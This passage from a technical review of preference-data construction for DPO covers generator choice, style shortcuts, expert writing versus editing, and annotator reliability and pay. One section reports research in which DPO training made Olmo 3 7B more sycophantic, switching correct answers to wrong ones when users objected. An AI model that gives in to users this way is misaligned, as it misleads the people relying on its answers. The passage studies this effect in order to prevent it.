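| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.58 | 60.87 | 61.80 | 62.08 | 62.63 |

The first quarter produced roughly half of the total gain with Llama and two fifths with Qwen. But keeping a quarter of the student's own answers was still worse than keeping none, whereas Pan and colleagues found that a small on-policy share helped. Their gain was mainly in open-ended conversation, which a judge model scores, while Cai and colleagues ran code against tests. The students had also just learned to write like GPT-4o, which wrote the chosen responses, so their mistakes may have been unusually close to the answers that DPO was meant to encourage.

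Cost is a weaker reason than quality for choosing a small generator. Sampling eight answers to each of the 24,248 problems took 2.37 H100-hours with the 14B model and 0.64 with the 3B model. At $2 an hour, using the 3B model saves about $3.50. The 0.5B model took 1.22 hours, more than the 7B model's 0.84, partly because its answers were much longer. The savings would matter more for a 72B student or for long reasoning traces.

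### Why a cruder mistake can teach more

Cai and colleagues explain their result with a small example. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the correct program is max(xs). One wrong program, min(xs), returns the smallest number. Another, max(0, max(xs)), fails only when every number is negative.

We can describe each program by two features. The first is +1 if the program takes the maximum and −1 if it takes the minimum. The second is 1 if it adds the zero and 0 if it doesn't. The correct program is then (1, 0), min(xs) is (−1, 0), and the near miss is (1, 1). DPO pushes the model in the direction of the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. If the correct program is chosen and min(xs) is rejected, the push is (2, 0), which strengthens the main idea of the task, taking the maximum. If the near miss is rejected instead, the push is (0, −1), which only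 corrects one detail, the added zero.

Neither mistake is better in every case, because a student that already takes the maximum reliably may need only the small correction. Cai and colleagues therefore describe each source by two quantities. One, a, is how much its rejected responses move the student's performance in either direction, compared with a baseline set. The other, c, is the share of that movement in the harmful direction. The net benefit is:

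net benefit = a(1 − 2c)

A source with a = 1 and c = 0.1 has a net benefit of 0.8, and one with a = 1 and c = 0.4 has 0.2. An even mixture has the average, 0.5. The theory guarantees an improvement only if the training steps are small enough, and a builder cannot measure a or c directly. To find out what makes the smaller models' answers useful, Cai and colleagues removed one property at a time. They paired each wrong program with a different problem, then also shuffled its tokens, and finally replaced it with gibberish of the same length.

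| Rejected responses | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more SFT) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Student's own original answers | 54.6 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled code from another problem | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Intact code from another problem | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Code for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

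Shuffled code no longer runs and contains no recognisable mistake, yet as a rejected response it beat gibberish by 0.5 to 0.7 points for every student. That is 40% to 92% of the advantage that intact code from another problem had over gibberish, so part of the benefit comes from the vocabulary of code, regardless of the specific error. For three of the four students, even gibberish was a better rejected response than the student's own wrong answers, which seem to have done active harm.

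Cai and colleagues attribute the harm to text that already has a high probability under the reference model. For the 14B student, the reference model gave tokens in the student's own post-SFT answers an average probability (geometric mean) of about 92%, compared with 68% for the 0.5B model's answers. Sources with less likely answers produced better students at all four sizes, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97, though each correlation is based on only five to eight sources.

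To test likelihood more directly, they then picked a likely, a random or an unlikely wrong answer to each problem from eight samples by the same model. They kept only problems where the three answers passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Unlikely answers beat likely ones for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

Likelihood cannot fully explain why the student's own mistakes make poor rejected responses, though. The 14B student's original answers and the 7B model's answers were about equally likely under the reference model, but training on the 7B model's answers produced a student that scored 2 points higher. Selecting the student's least likely wrong answers raised its score only to 59.9. The 7B model's most likely answers gave 61.5, even though they were much more likely under the reference model than the student's selected answers.

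### When style gives the label away

If one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, their stylistic habits can reveal which response is which. Curci and colleagues argue that DPO then rewards a model for learning style instead of quality. Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected generator uses them in 30%, independently of each other. Someone who sees only the bullet points, picks the response that has them, and guesses at random when both or neither do would identify the chosen response 75% of the time.

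| Which response has bullet points | Share of pairs | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | All |
| Only the rejected one | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | None |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | Half |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | Half |

The accuracy is 0.56 + 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.75. With p_chosen and p_rejected for the two rates, the same calculation gives:

accuracy = p_chosen(1 − p_rejected) + 1/2 [p_chosen · p_rejected + (1 − p_chosen)(1 − p_rejected)]

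Multiplying out the brackets cancels the products and leaves 1/2 + 1/2 (p_chosen − p_rejected). If the rejected generator uses bullet points more often, the guesser bets the other way, so only the size of the difference matters:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 |p_chosen − p_rejected|

Curci and colleagues assume that the two responses are independent, but the formula holds without that assumption. The formula also does not depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same two models does not weaken the shortcut.

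A dataset-wide average can hide the problem. Suppose one generator uses bullet points in 80% of its responses to mathematics prompts and 30% of its responses to coding prompts, the other does the reverse, and there are equal numbers of each kind of prompt. Both generators then use bullet points 55% of the time overall, so the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. Yet within each subject the guesser is right 75% of the time, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from code.

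Length is often a strong giveaway. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, and Gemma 2 27B's was longer than Gemma 2 9B's in 87%. In the dataset that the OLMo 2 developers had built from many models, the chosen response was longer in 55%. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had no such length bias, but they still trained weak models, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting. On GSM8K problems, they recorded 11 style features, including bold text, bullet points and boxed answers. A simple classifier that saw only these features separated chosen from rejected responses with a score of 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair picked as an extreme case. (The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one.)

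Models trained on single-pair data also sorted the pairs about 27 percentage points more accurately than models trained on the multi-model data, but improved less on benchmarks. This would be expected if the single-pair models had learned a shortcut, but it is not proof, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences and retrain.

### More generators or better labels

Using a single pair of models to generate responses, instead of many models, can remove most or all of the gain from preference training. Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B SFT on the preference data its developers had built with many generators, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. They then kept the prompts but regenerated the responses with single pairs of models, using the size rule from Geng and colleagues' recipe. Across five pairs, the average change was −0.14 points, ranging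 from −0.88 to 0.67.

This comparison changes two things, because the original dataset also used a judge model to label the responses. To test generator diversity alone, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and always labeled the higher-tier model's response as preferred. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks.

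| Trained model | Average of five single pairs | Best single pair | Nine generators, no judge | Original data, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Nine generators beat the average single pair for three of the four models, but they closed at most two fifths of the gap between that average and the judged data. Most of the improvement came from IFEval, one of the benchmarks Curci and colleagues had used to rank the generators. The best single pair did nearly as well as nine generators for two models and better for the other two. But the best pair was different almost every time, so a builder could not have known in advance which to use.

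This may also help explain why Geng and colleagues found that a single pair of models matched the Tülu 3 data. They tried 21 pairings, and the results varied widely, whereas Curci and colleagues averaged over their pairings.

The formula suggests why a judge helps so much. In the earlier example, two generators use bullet points 80% and 30% of the time. If a judge labels each pair and the first generator wins 60% of the time, for reasons unrelated to formatting, then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of the chosen responses have bullet points, as do 50% of the rejected ones. The accuracy of guessing from bullet points falls from 75% to 55%, with no new generators. This accuracy depends on how well a generator's identity predicts the label, and identity becomes less predictive only if each generator appears among both the chosen and rejected responses.

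Adding generators does not always help, and it may do harm in safety training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), cited by Cai and colleagues, reports that pairs from several models can teach superficial shortcuts in this setting. This could happen, for example, if one model writes most of the safe refusals and the others write most of the unsafe answers. The trained model could then learn the refusing model's phrasing without learning which requests to refuse. Having one model write both responses removes that link between style and safety, although a judge that favors a certain style can still create a new one.

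### A habit that no single example shows

Generators can differ in behaviour as well as style. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces one such difference through the training of Olmo 3 7B. In its test, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and the user then objects, for example by asking whether it is sure. The sycophantic agreement rate, the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer, rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 objections.

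The researchers traced most of the rise to the size-based half of the Olmo 3 data, which pairs responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. They then trained the SFT model on 15 new datasets with different pairs of generators. For each pair, they divided the chosen generator's sycophancy rate by the rejected generator's, and the logarithm of this ratio predicted the trained model's rate well. A linear fit accounted for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76). The next table gives five of the pairs.

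| Chosen generator (its rate) | Rejected generator (its rate) | Log ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

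Training on responses from Qwen3 14B produced a much more sycophantic model than training on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, even though Qwen gives in to the user only 5.3% of the time and Llama does so 44.9% of the time. DPO responds to the ratio between the model that writes the chosen responses and the one that writes the rejected responses, so a builder who tested only the first would have picked the wrong model.

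On the Tülu 3 prompts, the original judged data lowered Tülu 3 8B's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. The prompts did not cause this drop, because DPO raised the rate to 27.0% when the two Qwen3 models rewrote the responses to the same prompts.

Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the Olmo 3 examples had more than one turn. The user made a factual correction in only 11 examples, and sycophantic agreement followed in none of them. A judge model found that 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a stance the user had expressed. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the rejected one about nine times out of ten.

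Removing suspect examples barely helped either, even when the researchers filtered out 60,000. To find them, the researchers measured how the model's activations changed between SFT and DPO when users objected, then looked for pairs whose two responses differed in the same direction. The same method had previously removed 63% of another unwanted behaviour by filtering out 30,000 examples. The signal here seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset, as a difference in the use of bullet points might be.

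The size of the rise depends on the type of objection used to measure it. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the rate was 96.7% after DPO. The increase therefore applies to objections that offer no alternative answer, on factual multiple-choice questions, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that builders should audit generators as well as examples.

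### Why verified pairs can behave differently

Cai and colleagues' best datasets also used one model for the chosen responses and another for the rejected ones, so by Curci and colleagues' argument, models trained on them should have learned shortcuts. But every chosen program passed its tests and every rejected one failed, so the labels were always right, which the size rule doesn't guarantee.

The accuracy formula also works for correctness. Suppose the larger model solves 60% of problems and the smaller one 40%. Picking the correct response, and tossing a coin when both are right or both are wrong, predicts the label in 60% of pairs. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points predict the label in 75% of pairs, which makes them a better guide than correctness. In pairs verified to have a correct chosen response and an incorrect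 rejected one, correctness predicts the label every time, so no style feature can predict it better.

The students' earlier training may also have protected them. After SFT on GPT-4o's solutions, they presumably already wrote much like GPT-4o, so they had less of its style left to learn from DPO. OLMo 2 1B had not been trained to imitate the Qwen or Gemma models that wrote its chosen responses.

Verification resolves only some of the disagreement between the two accounts. The student's own post-SFT answers should resemble GPT-4o's in style, so under Curci and colleagues' theory they should make good rejected responses. In Cai and colleagues' tests, these answers gave the worst results for all but the largest student, where more SFT scored about the same. To separate the effects, researchers could rewrite a smaller model's wrong programs in GPT-4o's style, keep the errors, and test whether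 training with them still produces a better student.

### Testing generators before using them

A builder can look for both kinds of shortcut before paying for a full dataset. A short script can count features such as length, bullet points and bold text in each generator's responses to 500 prompts. The formula then gives the accuracy of guessing the label from each feature, with a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points. The builder should repeat this for each subject, with enough prompts in each, and compare the accuracies with how often a checker or judge agrees with the label. If a style feature predicts the label better than the checker does, the builder should verify the labels or change the generators.

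Each behavioural habit needs its own test, but testing several generators is cheap. The sycophancy test uses 11,000 short conversations per generator, and the 14B model in Cai and colleagues' cost figures wrote about 194,000 programs for less than $5 of computing time. The builder can then pair generators with similar rates of the habit, or let a judge pick responses from a large pool, as the sycophancy researchers suggest. Simply reversing the labels is not a remedy. With the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairs, it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 56% to 39%, partly because the model's answers became too long-winded to score.

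A small training run can fail to reveal this kind of problem. The sycophancy rate started at 12.5% and rose to only 14.3% with 10,000 of the Qwen3 pairs, but it reached 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. A builder who relies on a pilot run to find unwanted behavior should therefore use tens of thousands of pairs or test the generators directly.

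## Should annotators compare, edit or write responses?

Annotators who compare responses can only pick the better one, while those who edit or write responses can produce one better than any candidate. However, editing and writing take longer and lead to different mistakes. The few studies that measure how much this work improves the trained model suggest that newly written responses help mostly through SFT, and that revised responses make better preference pairs than new ones.

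### Time, cost and common mistakes

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that more than 6,400 annotators made for Nvidia. The average item has about 2,600 characters of conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each. Reading it takes about four minutes at 240 words a minute, and justifying the choice in one or two sentences, as annotators must, brings the total to about five. At $15 an hour, that costs $1.25 per annotator, about three times the $0.40 assumed earlier for a comparison. Each item needed three to five annotators.

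In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the same team had one group write feedback on each response and another edit the response to address that feedback. The editors received only responses of middling quality, because responses that most reviewers found perfectly helpful left nothing to improve and ones that most found unhelpful needed rewriting from scratch.

Writing is the slowest task. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts on Islamic thought curated 2,782 responses in about a year. Each expert averaged about eight a week, while also finding the prompts and reviewing other people's work. The times for editing and writing in the next table are assumptions.

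| Task | Time | Cost at $15 an hour | Cost at $50 an hour | Common mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two responses | 5 minutes | $1.25 | $4.17 | Favouring length, guessing |
| Edit one response | 15 minutes | $3.75 | $12.50 | Ignoring the feedback, deleting too much |
| Write one response | 30 minutes | $7.50 | $25.00 | Uneven quality, pasting in model text |

The figure for editing doesn't include the time spent on feedback. If three people each spend five minutes on feedback, editing a response takes as much work as writing a new one.

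Annotators who compare responses may use the same scale differently. Nvidia used two vendors, whose annotators worked on different subsets of the data. One vendor's annotators mostly called a response "better", while the other's more often said "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently or that one had easier prompts. A builder who selects pairs by preference strength could therefore favor pairs from one vendor.

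Editors in the early rounds of *HelpSteer3* often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The team thinks this happened because deleting text is easier than writing it.

Written responses can vary widely between writers. Sencar and colleagues' experts worked in three teams, and a judge model gave the teams' responses average ratings of 4.90, 3.87 and 3.91 out of 5. The team with the lowest average took 47% of its responses verbatim from language models.

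### What expert-written responses added

Sencar and colleagues wanted a model whose answers follow a framework based on Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. They built their pairs as follows:

1. An expert enters a question and sees answers from three models, one of which is the model to be trained.
2. The expert rates each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The question stays only if at least one answer is unacceptable.
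3. An expert writes a response, edits one of the answers or adapts an outside source.
4. Each unacceptable answer becomes a rejected response, usually with the expert's response as the chosen one.

This produced 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. In 91.0% of the pairs, the chosen response is expert-written, a category that probably includes some lightly edited model text. Each prompt yields 2.4 pairs on average, so a written response that costs $25 adds about $10 per pair.

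To measure the effect, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model three times: without the new data, with the curated responses added to SFT, and with both the responses and the pairs. The three senior experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Comparison | Prefer model without the addition | Prefer model with it | Tie | Both fail |
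|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding responses to SFT | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Adding responses and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Adding pairs to a model that has the responses | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The responses made up only about 0.1% of the SFT examples but had a large effect. The pairs made up almost 3% of the DPO data, but their effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The pairs were tested only after SFT had already taught the model most of the same responses, so it is unclear how much they could have achieved alone.

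The gain was also largest on prompts from the team that wrote nearly all of its responses. Experts preferred the SFT model 80% of the time on those prompts, compared with 41% on prompts from the team that wrote 90% of its responses and 33% on prompts from the team that took almost half from models. This order is what we would expect if human writing helped, but three teams with different topics and amounts of data can't establish a trend.

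The written responses also made the model's answers more than twice as long, and longer answers won more often. The framework calls for context and an account of scholarly disagreement, so some of the extra length is intended. The experts who judged the answers had also developed the framework, and they often disagreed about individual prompts.

The pairs may have had a small effect partly because a model could predict the labels from who wrote each response. People wrote 91% of the chosen responses and models wrote all of the rejected ones, so a model that could recognise human writing would guess about 95% of the labels correctly (all of the 91%, and half of the rest by chance). A language model polished and translated the responses, which may have hidden some of the difference between human and model writing.

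### What edits added

*HelpSteer3* used human edits to train an editing model, which allows a direct comparison between picking the best response and improving it. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which a judge model scores the responses. Using a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses per prompt raised the score to 88.5. Editing all 16 before picking the best raised it to 90.2. The 1.7-point gain from editing is about as large as the margins of error.

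Human annotators noticed a difference less often. On 44 prompts, they preferred the answer from a version of the editing system 16 times and the original model's 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times.

The feedback helped on hard prompts. On Arena Hard, an editing model trained without it scored 84.5, slightly below no editing at all, while the same kind of model with feedback scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval 2, which has easier prompts, editing scored higher without feedback (67.4) than with it (64.4). A builder may therefore be able to skip the feedback when the prompts are simple.

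The edits also improved models through SFT. Training the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the system's final answers, which were edited versions of its own responses, raised its score from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard and from 57.6 to 61.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 18.3 to 55.5 on Arena Hard, but most of that gain probably came from imitating a much larger model. The main experiments do not include DPO with the edited response as chosen and the original as rejected.

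When an annotator edits the chosen response, the edited version ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one, so a builder can form three pairs. Meta used human revisions for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) mention this work in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* but don't measure what the revisions added. Their impression is that Meta wanted larger differences in quality, whereas they wanted smaller and cleaner ones.

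### Revising as little as possible

CLAIR, a method from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, starts with a response from the model being trained. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, revises the response to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. The two should then differ mainly in what makes the revision better, so DPO has fewer spurious features to learn.

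The DPO loss helps explain why this could work. If a revision leaves the first 200 tokens unchanged, those tokens add the same amount to both responses' log ratios and cancel, so only the text from the first change onwards affects training. SFT has no such cancellation, so copied tokens count as much as corrected ones. As a result, the *HelpSteer3* editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged after SFT. Reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored good edits above unchanged copies stopped this copying.

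D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways to build pairs for the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows the change in Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero is a loss they designed to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, whereas DPO controls only the difference between the two probabilities.

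| Chosen over rejected | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August | SFT on chosen, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better over worse answer from other models | +1.1 | +4.3 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +2.9 |
| Better over worse answer from the model itself | +4.0 | +5.2 | +4.7 | +5.4 | +4.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the model's answer | +0.6 | +5.1 | +7.7 | +6.0 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new answer over the model's answer | −5.0 | −3.1 | −1.7 | −4.9 | +5.1 |

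The last two rows compare editing with writing most directly. In both, the same strong model supplied the chosen response, and the rejected response came from the model being trained. Revisions beat new answers by 5.6 and 8.2 points with DPO, but new answers did better by 2.4 points with SFT. This fits Sencar and colleagues' finding that written responses helped far more in SFT than in preference pairs.

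Revising is not clearly better than comparing, though. With DPO, pairs of the model's own answers scored 3.4 points higher than revisions in June and about the same in August. Revisions scored higher only with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO at first raises the rewards of both responses but later lowers them, which wastes a chosen response that is better than what the model can write. Each score is the best of 18 checkpoints, so it is somewhat optimistic.

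The revisions were less minimal than the name suggests. On average, 43% of the distinct tokens in a revision or its original appeared in both. The figure was 39% for two answers that the model wrote independently, and 24% for an answer from the model and a new one from GPT-4 Turbo. A language model wrote every revision, so the experiment does not show whether human editors would produce equally useful pairs.

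### Starting from a written criterion

A revision narrows the difference between two responses without specifying what the difference should be. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, begin with an explicit criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and look for pairs that differ in how well they meet it. Their method is called CAPS:

1. A language model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter.
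2. A pool of models writes 20 responses to each prompt.
3. A judge model that knows the criterion scores from 1 to 10 how well each response meets it. The same model, without seeing the criterion, scores overall quality. It gives each score three times, and the median counts.
4. A prompt stays only if responses that meet the criterion also have better overall quality. The difference between the two groups' average scores must be between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations.
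5. For each pair, the method compares the gap on the criterion with the gap in overall quality, and keeps the pair if the criterion gap is at least 60% as large.

The fourth step discards criteria that do not matter for a given prompt, such as citing sources in a short story. For the last step, write Δ_A for the gap on the criterion and Δ_B for the gap in overall quality. The attribution ratio and the score that ranks the remaining pairs are:

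AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B)

score = AR × Δ_B

Multiplied out, the score is the smaller of the two gaps. Suppose one pair has a criterion gap of 6 and a quality gap of 2, while another has gaps of 3 and 5. Their attribution ratios are 1 and 0.6, but their scores are 2 and 3, so the second pair ranks higher despite its lower ratio. The method therefore favours pairs with a reasonably large gap on both measures. Even a ratio of 1 does not show that the criterion caused the quality gap, because the better response could also be longer.

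Wang, Lu and colleagues used DPO to compare 20,000 CAPS pairs with 35,000 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 project. IFBench is a harder test of instruction following than IFEval. A judge model scores the creative writing.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 25.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| 35,000 human-labelled pairs | 84.5 | 32.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
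| 20,000 CAPS pairs | 86.3 | 35.0 | 68.6 | 74.5 |

This result does not show that criteria are better than human judgement. The human-labelled responses came from models that were popular in August 2024, including some with only 2 billion parameters, so the CAPS responses may have been better. Another tool had also extracted the criteria from the human-labelled dataset, so people's preferences still defined what counted as good.

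Comparisons that draw pairs from the same pool of responses are fairer. The criteria for PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal practice, came from about 2,000 provisions of Chinese law.

| How pairs were selected | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| At random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| By overall quality | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| By the criterion | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| By both, with CAPS | 35.0 | 47.9 |

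Using both scores added at least 3.3 points over using either one. Each result comes from a single training run, and 3.3 points on IFBench is about ten of 300 prompts. Random labels did more damage in law, where a fluent answer can rely on the wrong statute.

The judging is expensive. Each response needs six scores, and the medical version of the dataset took 5.38 million judge calls to produce 2,000 pairs. The estimated cost was $1,600 to $1,900, or $0.80 to $0.95 per pair, about twice the $0.40 assumed for a human comparison.

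Wang, Lu and colleagues reasonably criticise CLAIR for controlling differences only loosely, because its instruction to improve clarity, correctness and engagement allows several things to change at once. However, they misread a 43% figure as the similarity "between intended and actual attributions". It is the share of tokens that a revision and its original have in common, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not measure whether revisions changed the intended qualities.

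### A clean difference or a large improvement

When an editor changes only one thing, the resulting pair isolates that change, but the edited response keeps the original's other faults. Correcting one paragraph of an answer that rests on a false premise does not make the answer good. Sencar and colleagues' experts usually replaced answers that had fundamental errors and kept those that offered a useful foundation.

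The size of the improvement also depends on the model being trained. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that about 80% of the chosen responses they took from UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct. A small, clean correction to a weak answer may still leave it worse than what the model would write. This is a reason to revise the model's own answers, as CLAIR does.

A builder could therefore have people edit answers that are basically sound, then pair each edited answer with the original as the rejected response. Writers would replace the answers that need replacing, and the builder would use their responses for SFT first. A language model could also make a clean pair from a written response by copying it with one realistic mistake and no other changes. None of these studies tested that approach, and it would help only if the inserted mistakes resembled those the model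 actually makes.

### A protocol for combining the tasks

The next procedure combines steps from these projects, with some additions:

1. Write down the criteria, their order of importance and an example of each. Sencar and colleagues treated factual accuracy as a minimum requirement and then considered their framework.
2. Train the annotators and test them on sample items. Nvidia's first HelpSteer project admitted only people who passed a set of preliminary assignments.
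3. Show the responses in random order and ask for a rating of each one, such as great, acceptable or unacceptable. A comparison alone cannot reveal that both are poor.
4. Ask which response is better, by how much and why, in a sentence or two.
5. Offer a "neither is good enough" option that sends the item to an editor or writer. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* team discarded every item for which anyone chose such an option, and so lost prompts that most needed a better response.
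6. Have a second person label every item independently. If the two disagree about which response is better, a third person reads their reasons and decides, or records that the disagreement is legitimate.
7. Show each annotator some earlier items again, at least a few days later and with the two responses swapped.
8. Give editing to someone who did not write the feedback, and ask for a summary of the changes. *HelpSteer3* used a language model to check which points of feedback each summary addressed.
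9. Have another annotator compare the new response with the original without knowing which is which, and keep the pair only if the new one wins.

Many items may need a new response. In Sencar and colleagues' evaluation, experts said that both answers failed in 14 to 19% of judgements. Suppose a builder has two annotators compare each of 1,000 items, gets a third opinion on 20% of them, and repeats 100 comparisons. At $1.25 each, these 2,300 comparisons cost $2,875. If 15% of the items need a new response, writing those 150 responses at $25 each costs another $3,750, more than half of the total.

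### Measuring and paying for reliability

The repeated items make it possible to estimate how carefully each person works. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator judges an item carefully with probability η and otherwise picks a response at random. Even careful people sometimes change their minds, which a small number δ represents. The chance that two labels from the same person agree is then:

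agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Solving for η gives an estimate:

η = (2 × agreement − 1) / (1 − δ)

If someone repeats their earlier choice on 89 of 100 items and δ is 0.02, the estimate is 0.78 / 0.98, or about 0.80. The standard error is 0.06, so the true value is probably between 0.67 and 0.92.

The more common check is to compare an annotator's labels with an expert's, but this works poorly on close pairs, where two careful people often disagree. The formula is the same, except that c replaces 1 − δ. Here c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2), where p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers a given response and p_e is the probability that the expert does. The table shows how precisely 100 checks measure an annotator whose η is 0.8.

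| Check | c | Standard error of η |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Expert, pairs on which 90% of careful people agree | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Expert, pairs on which 65% of careful people agree | 0.09 | 1.11 |

η can only be between 0 and 1, so a standard error of 1.11 makes the last check useless. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that even an ideal expert would need 100 to 500 items per annotator on three of four real preference datasets.

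Repeated items can miss careless annotators, because the model is based on the assumption that careless people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent and so appear careful. Swapping the two responses reveals a habit of picking the one on the left, but not a preference for length. A builder should therefore mix in some items with a known answer, including a few in which the longer response is clearly wrong.

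The estimate also indicates how much a label is worth. On a pair with a clear answer, an annotator with care η errs at a rate of (1 − η)/2. By the formula that Xu, Parmar and colleagues used to compare model and human labels, each of that annotator's labels is worth η² of a correct one. This is 0.64 when η = 0.8 and 0.90 when η = 0.95, so the more careful annotator's labels are worth about 40% more.

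Pay can reward consistency through a bonus for reaching a threshold or one that rises steadily with agreement. Suppose the largest weekly bonus is $200. If it requires 90 matches out of 100, a person whose true rate is 89% wins or loses all of it almost by chance, while someone at 96% has little reason to improve. A bonus that rises steadily, set at $200 × (2 × agreement − 1), pays $156 at 89%, $196 at 99% and nothing for random labels.

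Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that steady pay works better in the long run. They measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it observed annotators' care directly. For n checked items, this shortfall is proportional to 1/n with steady pay and 1/√(n log n) with a threshold. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 therefore reduces the shortfall to about 25% of its earlier size with steady pay and 44% with a threshold. The proof assumes that annotators dislike uncertain income, and the supporting evidence comes from simulations based on real preference data. Paying for consistency could also encourage annotators to adopt a simple rule, which is another reason to include items with known answers.

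### When annotators disagree

Some disagreement between annotators comes from mistakes. When the *HelpSteer3* team inspected early feedback in which one person rated a response much lower than four others did, that person was usually mistaken. Other disagreement comes from different values or different readings of the prompt, and more careful work would not remove it. Sencar and colleagues' three senior experts had worked on the same framework for about a year, but their agreement on the 150 test prompts was only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three nevertheless preferred the newly trained models overall.

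*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports agreement of 0.89, but after removing much of the disagreement. For each item, the team kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the item if those were far apart. Suppose five people rate a pair as −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The three closest labels are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.7 and round to 2, "Response 2 is better". Two of the five people preferred Response 1, but the item counts as unanimous in the final dataset. The two agreement scores also use different scales and formulas, so they are not directly comparable.

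Showing annotators the same items again can help separate the causes of disagreement. If two annotators disagree and each changes their answer the second time, the responses are probably close in quality or the annotators were careless. If each gives the same answer again, they probably have different standards, and their written reasons may show what those are. For example, one may value brevity and the other completeness, and then the criteria should state which matters more. If the reasons show that they understood the question differently, the prompt needs rewriting.

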